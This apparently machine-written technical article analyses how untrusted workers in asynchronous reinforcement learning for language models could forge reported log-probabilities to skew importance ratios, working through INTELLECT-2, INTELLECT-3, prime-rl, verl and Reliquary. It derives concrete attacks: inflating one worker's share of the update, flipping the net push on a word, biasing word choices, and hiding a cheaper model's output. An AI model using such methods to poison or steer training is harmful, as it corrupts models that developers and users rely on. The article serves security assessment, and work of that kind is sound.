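# Forged sampling log-probabilities in asynchronous reinforcement learning on untrusted machines

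## How a trainer uses log-probabilities from older copies of the model

In the reinforcement learning stage of building a language model, the model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning widely for mathematics, programming and tool use, where a program can check the answers. Writing the answers is slow, so many systems use asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which separate machines write answers with a slightly old copy of the model while the main cluster continues training. The old and new copies give different probabilities to the same text. The trainer (the trusted machines that compute the updates) corrects for the difference by weighting every token with a ratio of two probabilities, one of which can come from the machine that wrote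 the answer.

The machine that generates the tokens may belong to someone the developer has no reason to trust. If it reports false probabilities, it changes how much those tokens count in training. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that forges these values and then measures the trained model, so the evidence for concern comes from derivation and from measurements of unintentional numerical error.

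### From a prompt to an advantage

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Generation software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. One complete answer is called a rollout, and a machine that generates rollouts is called a worker.

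The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. The product of a few thousand numbers below one is often too small for a computer to store, so software keeps their natural logarithms and adds them instead. A token drawn at probability 0.20 has a log-probability of −1.609. Differences between log-probabilities are measured in nats.

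A response is usually scored only after its last token. For example, *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that the company Prime Intellect trained with the help of outside contributors' machines. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with no partial credit for code that passes only some of its tests. An answer that misses a requested length receives a small penalty.

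A score of 1 means little until one knows how hard the prompt was. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

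$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

INTELLECT-2 used 16 answers per prompt. If four are right and we ignore the length penalty, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including pointless tokens in right answers and sensible tokens in wrong ones. If all 16 were right, the advantages would all be zero, so the group would not affect training through them, though generating it would have taken just as much compute. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore keep sampling until they have a full batch of answers with nonzero advantages.

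For each token, the optimizer then computes a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely in its context, and scales it by the advantage. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### The importance ratio

All of this assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. Write π for the current policy, meaning the model as the trainer holds it while computing an update, and μ for the behavior policy, the distribution from which the worker actually drew each token. The trainer wants an average over the answers π would write, and it has answers that μ wrote. For any quantity f that depends on the answer y, two lines of algebra connect them:

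$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,f(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

The derivation only requires multiplying and dividing by μ(y), which must be positive wherever π(y) is. The ratio π(y)/μ(y) is called the importance ratio.

Suppose a worker drew a token at probability 0.20, and the model has since changed so that the same token in the same context now has probability 0.30. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. Software computes it by subtracting the old log-probability from the new one, which gives −1.204 − (−1.609) = 0.405 nats, and then raising e to the power 0.405. In 1,000 draws from the old model in that context, about 200 give this token and 800 give something else. With a weight of 1.5, the 200 count as 300, and with a weight of 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, the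 other 800 count as 700. The weights are right because 1,000 draws from the new model would give those counts on average.

The update multiplies the advantage by the ratio. If our token is in one of the four right answers above, its gradient gets a weight of 1.5 × 1.73, or about 2.6, while a freshly sampled token's gradient would get 1.73. Most systems also limit the ratio, by clipping or a similar rule. The correction holds only on average over many samples, and the weighted gradient from a single token can be far off.

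Synchronous systems can also train on old data. A trainer that takes several optimizer steps on one batch is using text from an earlier policy by the second step, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces importance sampling for this case. Asynchronous training widens the gap between the policy that generated the text and the policy being trained, and it moves the sampling to other machines.

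### One ratio per token, or one for the whole answer

The derivation above treats each answer as a whole, and the exact ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. This product can grow quickly as the answer gets longer. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of a widely used open-source training library, gives an example in which every token has a ratio of 1.1. The product is about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100 tokens. Reasoning models write answers of many thousands of tokens.

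PPO and GRPO avoid the explosion by giving each token its own ratio and ignoring the rest. The token ratio corrects for the choice of that token given the text before it, but not for the earlier text itself, which the old model also wrote and the new model might rarely produce. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that the token ratio is biased but has low variance, while the full product is unbiased but very noisy. They propose multiplying the ratios only up to the current token, because later ratios add noise without correcting anything. Their proof assumes that the advantage depends only on the text up to that token. GRPO's advantage depends on the whole answer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

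Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, are harsher on the token ratio. They argue that one draw from each next-token distribution is too little for the weight to do its job, and that the resulting noise builds up over long answers until training collapses. They replace it with the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios, applied equally to all its tokens. This is stable, but it is no longer an exact correction either. Here is how the four options would weight the tenth token of a 100-token answer in which every token's ratio is 1.1:

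| Ratio | Tokens it covers | Weight on token 10 | Corrects for the earlier text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level (PPO, GRPO) | token 10 | 1.1 | no |
| Prefix product (Zhang and colleagues) | tokens 1 to 10 | 2.6 | yes |
| Full product | tokens 1 to 100 | 13,780 | yes, with much more noise |
| Geometric mean (Zheng and colleagues) | tokens 1 to 100, averaged | 1.1 | no |

Despite the criticism, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the token ratio in *FlashREINFORCE*, a training method from NVIDIA, and put a bound on what the ratio misses. The bound grows with the square of the drift between the two policies, summed over all positions in the answer, so doubling the drift at every position quadruples the bound. They conclude that a trainer should drop whole answers that have drifted too far, because dropping single tokens leaves the remaining tokens in the same stale context.

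The choice between a token-level rule and a whole-answer rule also matters when a trainer relies on log-probabilities reported by untrusted machines. One wrong probability changes the weight of a single token under a token-level rule, but changes the weight of every token in the answer under a whole-answer rule.

### Why rollouts go stale

A synchronous system generates a batch, trains on it, and only then generates the next. The trainer and the machines that finish early must wait for the slowest answer. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70% to over 90% of each synchronous step. In the paper's own runs, which had shorter answers, generation took 49% and 58%. Running generation and training at the same time avoids much of the waiting.

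The drawback of asynchronous training is staleness, the number of training updates between the model that generated a rollout and the model now in training. Systems often cap it. *DORA* (2026) describes an asynchronous design in which the trainer's version number can exceed the rollout's by at most a fixed K, and the trainer computes each rollout's probability ratio against the version that generated it.

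A single rollout can also span several versions, if new weights arrive while the worker is still generating it. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) have the worker record a version number and a log-probability for every token. They split the average lag into the part that builds up during generation and the part that builds up while the finished rollout waits in a queue. Suppose a worker generates half an answer with version 10 and half with version 12, finishes while the trainer is at version 12, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. Half the tokens are five versions old and half are three, so the average lag is four versions, with one from generation and three from the queue.

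Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different caps on staleness and found that looser caps slowed early learning, most visibly at a cap of eight. Jaghouar and colleagues saw no loss of reward at lags of up to four, though they tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with contexts of 2,048 tokens, while their main run allowed 32,000. Hu and colleagues kept a 30-billion-parameter model stable for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight, with a strict filter on drifted answers. These results are reasonably consistent with each other. A lag of a few updates seems to do little harm, and a longer lag does some, depending on the correction and filtering used.

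### INTELLECT-2: strangers' machines and a slow broadcast

New weights reach workers almost immediately inside one data center. INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, had to send them to untrusted workers over the public internet, which makes it a good example of how staleness arises in that setting.

Outside contributors ran the workers on mixed hardware. The workers downloaded weights, generated rollouts and uploaded them as files. They also executed the code that the model wrote for programming tasks. Trusted validators checked the uploads, partly by using activation proofs to verify that a rollout came from the right model. The sender of a rejected file was penalized and removed from the pool. The trainer, a trusted cluster, read the accepted files, computed the updates and released new weights through relay servers.

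The weights were 62 GB, and broadcasting them to all workers took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, enough verified rollouts for a batch had arrived about 22 minutes after the broadcast ended, or 36 minutes after the trainer released the weights. A training step also took about 22 minutes, so when a full batch from one set of weights was ready, the trainer was well into its second step beyond them and could use the batch only in the third. In the run with longer answers, the wait was about 43 minutes and each step took 21, so the lag was nearly the same. Jaghouar and colleagues call this two-step asynchrony, whereas a centralized system with fast links needs only one step.

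Each step here used 4,096 rollouts (16 answers to each of 256 prompts), split into eight optimizer updates of 512 rollouts. If a batch is two steps old, the weights have changed 16 times before the trainer first uses it and 23 times before the last of its eight updates. Lag can be counted in steps or in optimizer updates, so comparing figures between systems requires knowing which unit each one uses.

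### The number only the worker saw

To form the ratio for a token, the trainer needs the probability π gives it now and the probability μ gave it when the worker drew it. The trainer can compute the current probability from the submitted text and its own weights, and it can recompute the reward by running the checker on the answer again. But the worker's generation software produced the sampling probability during the draw, and only the worker observed it directly. Running the text through a saved copy of the old weights on trusted machines gives a close value, but not necessarily the same one. *Stale but Stable* (2026) splits the logarithm of the ratio into a part due to changed weights and a part due to different software, and the software part can be nonzero even when the weights are identical. Hu and colleagues store the worker's original value with the rollout for this reason, whereas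 INTELLECT-2 computed its log-probabilities on the training cluster. A trainer that uses the stored value relies on the worker to report it truthfully. In the example above, a worker that drew its token at 0.20 and reports 0.10 raises the ratio from 1.5 to 3 without changing the submitted text.

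## Finding out which log-probabilities enter the update

The doubled ratio matters only if the trainer divides by the sampling probability the worker reported. Some trainers instead compute this probability themselves by running the submitted text through a model on their own machines, and others use no sampling probability at all. Assessing a system therefore starts with tracing the ratio's denominator to its source.

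Papers often don't make this clear. They write the denominator as a policy, usually μ or π with the subscript "old", but the code may use either a reported value or a recomputed one. INTELLECT-2, for example, gives a formula that can mislead readers about this.

### INTELLECT-2 ignored its workers' log-probabilities

INTELLECT-2 was trained on rollouts from outside contributors and used an importance ratio. Jaghouar and colleagues give the standard GRPO objective, in which the policy in the denominator is also the policy that sampled the answers. This suggests that the contributors supplied the denominators, but it does not establish that they did.

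But they say the trainer computed log-probabilities with the start-of-step policy (the trainer's model when it begins a batch), not with the policy that generated the rollout. The workers ran vLLM, an open-source program for fast generation. Its log-probabilities were numerically unstable, so the team ignored them and computed its own on the training cluster. The team had also used the verl library as a reference, and verl did the same at the time.

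A worker could therefore not have changed the ratio by forging its log-probabilities. Jaghouar and colleagues don't present this as a security measure, and the protection seems to have been a side effect of solving a numerical problem.

The choice also meant that the ratio could correct only for policy changes within a training step. At the first of a batch's eight optimizer updates, the current policy was the same as the start-of-step policy, so every ratio was 1. By the eighth, the ratio reflected seven updates of drift. The trainer in effect treated two-step-old text as if the start-of-step model had written it, so the ratio never reflected the 16 updates between generation and first use, or the difference between the generation and training software.

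INTELLECT-2's workers could still report false rewards. They ran the tests for programming tasks and submitted rewards and advantages along with the text. Validators checked that these numbers fell within set bounds, but the paper's list of checks doesn't include scoring the answers again. In the earlier group, where four of 16 answers were right, suppose a worker reports one wrong answer as right. That answer's advantage goes from −0.58 to +1.48, so training makes its tokens more likely instead of less likely. A false log-probability in the importance ratio can change the size of a token's update but can't reverse its direction, because the ratio is always positive. An assessor of this system therefore has more reason to worry about false rewards than false log-probabilities.

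### INTELLECT-3 and later versions of prime-rl

Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 on its own framework, prime-rl, but later versions of the framework use the log-probabilities that the inference engine returns. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model that the company trained with a newer version. A coordinating program collects each finished rollout's reward and tokens, along with log-probabilities taken directly from vLLM. The objective divides the trainer's probability for each token by the generating policy's probability, and drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range.

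The reason is much the same numerical problem that led the INTELLECT-2 team to ignore vLLM's values. Senghaas and colleagues report that the disagreement between vLLM and the training software can crash a run several days in unless the objective accounts for it. If the trainer recomputes the denominator with its own software, the disagreement disappears from the ratio, but the tokens still come from vLLM's distribution. Dividing by vLLM's value keeps the disagreement in the ratio, where the objective can correct for it or drop the token.

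Recording each log-probability when its token is sampled is also convenient when the weights change in the middle of an answer. INTELLECT-3's generation servers paused to load new weights as soon as the weights were ready, then continued the same rollouts. Each stored log-probability comes from the version of the weights that sampled that token. To recompute the sampling probabilities, a trainer would need the old weights and a record of which version generated each part of the answer.

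INTELLECT-3 could rely on the stored values because Prime Intellect operated the workers itself. The reinforcement learning ran on 60 eight-GPU machines in one 512-GPU cluster, where 16 machines trained the model and 44 generated text. A false log-probability could only have come from a fault or from an intruder inside the cluster.

An earlier page of the framework's documentation, Prime Intellect's *Async*, described a default objective that also divided by the probability under the policy that generated the rollout, with a cap on the ratio. The default lag was two steps, to leave time for sending weights over the internet, which decentralized training needs. The defaults therefore combined an objective that depends on the sampling probability with a schedule meant for machines outside the data center. Whoever deploys the framework decides whether to use machines with trustworthy owners.

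In the current documentation, Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, rollouts from the model in training carry their sampling log-probabilities, and a new default loss uses them. The company calls it Importance Policy Optimization (IPO). With the default settings, and writing A for the advantage, the loss for one token is:

$$-\,\mathbb{1}\big(|\pi-\mu|\le 0.1\big)\,A\,\frac{\pi}{\mu}\;+\;0.001\,\log^2\frac{\pi}{\mu}$$

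The indicator at the front is 1 if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The sampling probability μ appears three times, so finding the ratio isn't enough. It is in the indicator, which determines whether the token's advantage counts, in the ratio, which weights the advantage if it does, and in a small penalty on the gap between the two policies. The penalty depends on neither the indicator nor the advantage, and it pulls the model's probability toward the value the worker reported. A false μ therefore has some effect even on a token that fails the indicator's test. The penalty's coefficient is small, but its pull can go against the advantage, which a false value in the ratio alone can't do.

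Operators can replace the default loss with a custom function, which receives the trainer's current log-probabilities and those from generation, but no separate set from the start of the step. The documentation's example of a PPO-style loss uses the generation probabilities as the denominator of its ratio. An operator who copies this example therefore gets a ratio that depends on the workers' reports, whereas the ratio from the same formula in INTELLECT-2 did not.

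The framework also has a mode in which a frozen outside model writes the text and the trainer learns to imitate that text token by token. This mode has no importance ratio, so the trainer doesn't need the outside model's log-probabilities.

### verl can recompute and still use the reported value

A trainer that recomputes log-probabilities may still use the sampling log-probabilities in the update, as verl does in its decoupled mode. Li explains that verl distinguishes the policy that generated the rollout, the start-of-step policy, and the current policy. The decoupled mode runs the text through the start-of-step policy on the trainer and then uses two ratios. The correction weight divides the start-of-step probability by the generating policy's probability, and the PPO ratio divides the current probability by the start-of-step probability.

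In the earlier example, the worker drew a token at probability 0.20, and that token now has probability 0.30. Suppose the start-of-step policy gave it 0.25. Ignoring any limits on the ratios, the trainer multiplies a correction weight of 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25 by a PPO ratio of 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2 and gets 1.5. If the worker reports 0.10 instead of 0.20, the correction weight becomes 2.5 and the product becomes 3. The trusted probability, 0.25, cancels out of the product, so the false report has the same effect as if the trainer had not recomputed any probabilities.

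verl's bypass mode skips the recomputation and treats the generating policy as the old policy, so the ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 with an honest report and 3 with the false one. Only when the operator uses decoupled mode and turns the correction off does the report lose its influence. The weight is then 1.2 whatever the worker sends, which is how INTELLECT-2 worked.

Li (2025) warns against this in *Rollout Correction*, the practical guide to these settings. He writes that many implementations assume the start-of-step policy generated the data, that this is mathematically wrong when a different policy did, and that the mistake leads to training collapse. Using the worker's reported sampling probability gives a better correction if the worker is honest, but it lets a dishonest worker manipulate the update. I see no way around this conflict as long as the correction needs the sampling probability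 and only an untrusted worker has it.

Several settings in verl decide which case applies:

- `calculate_log_probs` makes the generation side return log-probabilities. The correction requires it, but turning it on doesn't by itself mean that the values affect training.
- `bypass_mode` puts the reported values where the recomputed ones would otherwise go. A variable called "old log-probability" can therefore hold either, depending on the configuration.
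- `rollout_is` turns on the correction weights. An optional extra setting rescales these to average 1 across the batch, so one worker's inflated weights reduce the weight of everyone else's tokens.
- `rollout_rs` drops tokens or whole answers whose ratios look wrong. If an operator uses it without correction weights in decoupled mode, reported values don't scale any token's gradient, but they still decide what the trainer leaves out.

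For fully asynchronous training, verl's *Recipe* also lists `use_rollout_log_probs=True`, which takes the log-probabilities from the generation side. This setting is especially important to check because operators have the most reason to use machines in other places when training is asynchronous.

Reading the configuration can still miss a use of the reported log-probabilities elsewhere in the code. A direct test is to save one batch, change the reported values, and compute the update again from the same weights. If the gradient and the set of dropped tokens stay the same, apart from numerical noise, the reported values don't enter the update. Changing only one worker's values works best, because rescaling across the batch can cancel a change applied to every worker. Testing both an increase and a decrease also helps, because a cap may hide one of them.

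### Exposure needs untrusted workers and reported values

A false log-probability is a security problem only if an untrusted party supplies it and the trainer uses it. INTELLECT-2 used untrusted workers, but its trainer didn't use the log-probabilities they reported. The INTELLECT-3 trainer did use workers' log-probabilities, but the project ran those workers itself.

A design can also avoid the combination by leaving out sampling probabilities. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes Reliquary, an open network that pays independent operators for the text they generate and whose trainer reads only their tokens. They argue that a reported probability is an attack surface because it sets the weight of the reporter's own tokens, and that the trainer can't recompute it exactly, partly because the version of the model the worker used is unknown. Their evidence for the first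 point is the form of the correction. Their experiments compare training methods under honest mismatch, not under forged probabilities.

| System | Who runs the workers | Source of the denominator | Does a false report matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | outside contributors | trainer, using the start-of-step policy | no |
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect, on its own cluster | vLLM's value from the draw | it would, but no outsider supplied one |
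| prime-rl, current default | whoever the operator chooses | sampling value stored with the rollout | yes, if workers are untrusted |
| verl, bypass mode | whoever the operator chooses | generation-side value | yes, if workers are untrusted |
| verl, decoupled mode with correction | whoever the operator chooses | recomputed value and generation-side value | yes, if workers are untrusted |
| verl, decoupled mode with weights and filters off | whoever the operator chooses | trainer, using the start-of-step policy | no |
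| Reliquary | independent paid operators | no sampling probability | no |

None of the three named training runs in the table was exposed in this way, but an operator could expose a run without changing the loss. Senghaas and colleagues note that prime-rl's generation servers can span several clusters. If a stranger owned one of those servers, its reported log-probabilities would go directly into the default objective.

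### What a worker controls

The designs also differ in what workers supply besides log-probabilities. An INTELLECT-2 worker supplied tokens, rewards and advantages. It couldn't choose its prompts, because a formula picked them using the worker's address, the training step and the worker's number of submissions, and validators repeated the calculation.

In the INTELLECT-3 design, a stranger's generation server would supply only tokens and log-probabilities. The operator's own software picks the prompts, scores the answers, and runs generated code in the operator's sandboxes. Moving the scoring to trusted machines removes the larger vulnerability in INTELLECT-2, but dividing by vLLM's values creates a different one if the server isn't trustworthy.

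A Reliquary worker supplies only the tokens, and the network's coordinator scores them. The worker can still withhold a group of answers after seeing how they turned out, if it forfeits its pay. Fanucci and El Hassani concede that their guarantee doesn't cover such selection.

### Why a worker would misreport

The simplest attack is to wreck the run by reporting log-probabilities far below the true ones, which produces very large ratios regardless of the text's content. There is indirect evidence that large ratios do harm. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a major cause of instability in their own runs was the lack of an upper limit on ratios for tokens with negative advantages, and training became much steadier once they added one. Those ratios arose without an attacker, so the result gives little indication of how much damage a deliberate attack could do to a trainer with limits in place.

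Steering the model toward a particular behavior is harder. The worker needs rollouts that contain the behavior. It reports probabilities that are too low for those tokens, to increase their weight, and too high for others, to reduce theirs. It also needs to know the sign of the advantage, since extra weight on an answer with a negative advantage makes the behavior less likely. Even if trusted machines do the scoring, a worker could sometimes make a good guess at the sign. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-3's environments, including the scoring code, so a worker in a similar system could score its own answers.

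A worker may also not care about the model and just want to do less work for the same pay. It can generate with a smaller model or a compressed version of the right one. Fanucci and El Hassani calculate that if Reliquary paid for matching tokens without a minimum quality, a worker using an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, would be paid for 59% more tokens per second by storing the weights in 4 bits.

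A worker like this has a reason to forge log-probabilities even though it doesn't care about training. Suppose the cheap model samples a token with probability 0.40, and the right model would have given it 0.20. If the trainer's model still gives it 0.20, an honest report produces a ratio of 0.5, which is the right correction but also a sign that a different model generated the text. If the worker reports 0.20 instead, the ratio is 1 and that sign disappears. The trainer then learns from the cheap model's text as if its own model had generated it.

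A worker can get the plausible number with little compute. Jaghouar and colleagues consider a worker that generates text with a small model, then runs the finished text through the right model to produce a valid activation proof. That second run also gives the right model's log-probability for every token. Checking a finished text this way can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, so the worker keeps most of the compute it saved by using the small model. I find this the most realistic of the deliberate cases because the worker gains from it and needs no hostility toward the developer.

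Finally, a worker can misreport log-probabilities by accident. It might sample at one temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is) and record log-probabilities for another. Faults can also be more common on some hardware. In an early version of Reliquary's software, a counter reset whenever the generation program ran short of memory and paused a request. This affected 47.5% of honest rollouts on the RTX 3090 but 21.5% on the A6000, which has more memory. The fault changed the random numbers used to draw tokens, not the reported probabilities, but a bug in recording log-probabilities could also affect some cards more than others.

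A trainer often can't distinguish faulty log-probabilities from forged ones. During Reliquary's main training run, automatic checks stopped a worker that Fanucci and El Hassani describe only as "broken or forging". A system that expelled workers over suspicious log-probabilities, as INTELLECT-2 did over rejected files, could therefore lose honest contributors with older graphics cards.

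## Calculating what a false log-probability does to the update

If a trainer divides by the probability a worker reports and nothing limits the resulting ratio, the exact effect of a false report follows from algebra. Real systems do limit the ratio, but a limit is hard to judge without knowing what would happen without it. Figures without a named paper are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a training run.

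### A false report multiplies the advantage by exp(−e)

Let e be the report error, meaning the reported log-probability minus the true one. (To keep the letter free, exp stands for the exponential function.) The reported probability is then μ·exp(e), and the trainer computes

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu\,\exp(e)}=\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,\exp(-e)$$

In the earlier example, the worker reported a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.20. The error is −0.693 nats, which multiplies the ratio by exp(0.693) = 2.

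To see the effect on average, fix one context and sum over every token v that the worker might draw there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(v)}{\mu(v)\exp(e(v))}\,A(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)\right]=\sum_v \pi(v)\,\big[\exp(-e(v))\,A(v)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi(v)$$

The μ(v) from the sampling cancels the μ(v) in the denominator. The resulting update is the one a trainer would make with fresh samples from its own model, as if the worker had multiplied each advantage by exp(−e). This assumes that the worker drew its tokens from μ, because text that nobody sampled has no true log-probability to compare with the reported one.

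Since exp(−e) is always positive, a false report changes the size of the ratio's push on a token but not its sign. The penalty in prime-rl's default loss can push the other way. But if the ratio would be 1 under honest reporting, even an error of −5 nats makes the penalty push the token down with a strength of only 0.01, compared with advantages that are usually around 1.

The sign rule also applies only to each occurrence of a word separately, so a worker that knows how its answers scored can get around it. Take the group in which four of 16 answers were right, with advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, and suppose the same word begins two right answers and two wrong ones. With honest reports and ratios of 1, the four pushes on that word add up to +2.31. If the worker reports the word's log-probability 1.386 nats too low in the two wrong answers, those two pushes grow fourfold and the total becomes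 −1.15. No single push has changed sign, but the trainer now pushes the word's probability down instead of up. The sign rule therefore doesn't guarantee which way the model will move.

### The ratio has a floor but no ceiling

A probability can't exceed 1, so a true log-probability is never positive. If the trainer rejects positive values, the ratio's denominator can't exceed 1, and the ratio can't fall below π, the trainer's own probability for the token. In the example, where π is 0.30, a worker that reports a probability of 1 cuts the ratio from 1.5 to 0.30. The worker can also raise the ratio to 3,000 by reporting 0.0001, or to 300 million by reporting one in a billion.

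The floor is highest for high-probability tokens. If the worker's model and the trainer's both assign a token a probability of 0.95, over-reporting can remove only 5% of its weight. Such tokens are common. Fanucci and El Hassani compared two numerical precisions for the last layer of the same model. The two picked different tokens at 0.56% of all positions, but at 1.08% of positions where no token's probability reached 0.99. Together, these rates imply that some token had a probability of 0.99 or more at about half of all positions.

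The same floor appears in Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, who study honest disagreement between generation and training software. They write the ratio as

$$k = p + (1-p)\,\exp(\varepsilon)$$

where p is the training software's probability and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token (log-odds being the logarithm of p/(1−p)). The exponential is positive, so k always exceeds p, and it grows without bound as ε does. They then measured ε on a trained mixture-of-experts model, a type that routes each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The average of exp(ε) was 7.07, but the average of its square was 9.2 million, which means that a few tokens had enormous values. Even after the factor 1−p had shrunk most of these, Yu and colleagues' bound on the gradient's error was more than 20 times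 as high with exact correction as with none. All of this came from honest software, so a forger who wants large ratios is adding to a tail that already exists.

The floor gives less protection than it seems to, because a worker that wants an answer to have no effect can choose not to submit it. If the rule multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in an answer, the floor is the trainer's probability for the whole answer, which is close to zero for any long text. If the trainer gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, a worker can reduce the answer's weight to about 10⁻⁴⁶ by reporting a probability of 1 for every token.

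### Small errors add up over a long answer

Suppose a worker reports every log-probability 0.01 nats too low, so that a token sampled with probability 0.500 is reported as having probability 0.495. This raises a token-level ratio by 1%, which hardly matters. Over 1,000 tokens, the errors sum to −10 nats, and the product of the ratios rises by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. The geometric mean of the ratios rises by only 1%, because it divides the sum of the log-ratios by the number of tokens before taking the exponential.

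| Report error in a 1,000-token answer | Token-level ratio | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 on every token | × 1.01 on every token | × 22,026 | × 1.01 |
| −10 on one token | × 22,026 on that token only | × 22,026 | × 1.01 |
| −10 on one token, +0.01 on the rest | × 22,026 on one, × 0.99 on the rest | × 1.01 | × 1.00 |

Both whole-answer rules depend only on the sum of the errors, so a worker can offset a large error on one token with small opposite errors on the others, as in the last row, if the other tokens' probabilities are low enough to over-report. The weight of the answer stays almost the same, so the worker gains nothing under a pure product rule. But the offset errors can affect training in a system that filters answers by their average ratio and weights each token by its own ratio, a combination that Li recommends for reasons unrelated to security.

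Multiplying the ratios across tokens also means that a uniform error gives longer answers more weight. If every token's log-probability is reported 0.01 nats too low, an answer of 100 tokens gets 2.7 times its proper weight and one of 1,000 tokens gets 22,000 times. Long answers then dominate the update, both among the right answers it makes more likely and among the wrong ones it makes less likely. At around 8,900 tokens, well within the length of a reasoning model's answers, the error factor alone exceeds the largest value that a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold.

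Random errors from an honest machine mostly cancel because they have both signs. If 1,000 independent errors average zero and are each about 0.01 nats in size, their sum is typically about 0.32 nats, which changes the product of the per-token ratios by a factor of at most 1.4. Errors this small produce a large change only if they mostly have the same sign, whether they come from a forger or from a bug such as recording log-probabilities at the wrong temperature.

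### A constant error changes how much one worker counts

Under a token-level rule, a worker that subtracts the same amount from every log-probability multiplies all its advantages by the same factor w. Its tokens keep their sizes relative to one another, but they grow relative to everyone else's. If the worker supplies a share f of the batch, its share of the total push is

$$\text{influence}=\frac{wf}{wf+1-f}$$

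This assumes the unweighted gradients are all the same size and everyone else has a weight of 1. A participant with 5% of the data and a weight of 100 has an influence of 5 / 5.95, or 84%.

| Share of the batch | Weight 2 (error −0.69) | Weight 10 (error −2.30) | Weight 100 (error −4.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |

A worker that supplies a fraction f of the data needs a weight of (1−f)/f to reach half of the total. That weight is 19 for a worker with 5% of the data and 99 for one with 1%, so the worker with 1% can match everyone else combined by reporting log-probabilities 4.6 nats too low.

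Influence here is a share of the gradients' summed lengths, which isn't the same as control over how the model changes. If the worker's rollouts are ordinary, their gradients point in the same direction as everyone else's on average, and the main effect of the extra weight is noise. For example, if 26 rollouts in an update of 512, the size INTELLECT-2 used, have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the update is about as noisy as one with 37 equally weighted rollouts. That figure comes from the usual formula for effective sample size, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. If the worker's rollouts are unusual, because a different model wrote them or because the worker chose which ones to submit, their unusual gradients still make up 84% of the summed lengths.

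Rescaling the weights to average 1, an option in verl, doesn't reduce this share. In the 5% example, the average before rescaling is 5.95, so the worker's weight falls from 100 to 16.8 and each honest weight from 1 to 0.17, which leaves the ratio at 100 to 1.

Gradient-norm clipping, a common safeguard against unstable training, has a similar weakness. It shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold, without changing its direction. If the honest data contributes a gradient of length 0.95 and the worker's data contributes one of length 5 at a right angle to it, their sum has a length of 5.09. Clipping the sum to length 1 leaves 0.98 in the worker's direction and 0.19 in the honest one. The step is no longer dangerously large, but the model moves only about a fifth as far in the honest direction as it would have without the worker.

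### An error that varies by token changes what the model learns

Most choices of words have no effect on whether an answer is right. Both "thus" and "so" may lead to the same proof, and both then get the same advantage. An honest trainer learns nothing from such a choice on average, because the gradients of the alternatives cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(v)}{\mu(v)}\nabla\log\pi(v)\right]=\sum_v\nabla\pi(v)=\nabla 1=0$$

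For the same reason, a trainer can subtract a constant baseline from every reward without biasing the update. With false reports, the sum becomes

$$\sum_v \exp(-e(v))\,\nabla\pi(v)$$

If e is the same for every token, the factor comes out of the sum and the result is still zero. If e varies, the terms no longer cancel, and any constant part of the advantage now changes the model.

Suppose the model gives "thus" and "so" a probability of 0.5 each, the advantage is +1 for both, and the worker draws 1,000 times. Each "thus" raises that word's logit (its raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities) by 0.5, and each "so" lowers it by 0.5, so 500 of each cancel. If the worker instead reports 0.25 for "thus" and the true 0.5 for "so", every "thus" counts double, and the changes to the logit add up to 500 − 250 = +250. Training then makes the model favor "thus", even though it earned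 no more reward than "so". The two reported values add up to 0.75 instead of 1, but the trainer receives only the value for the word drawn each time.

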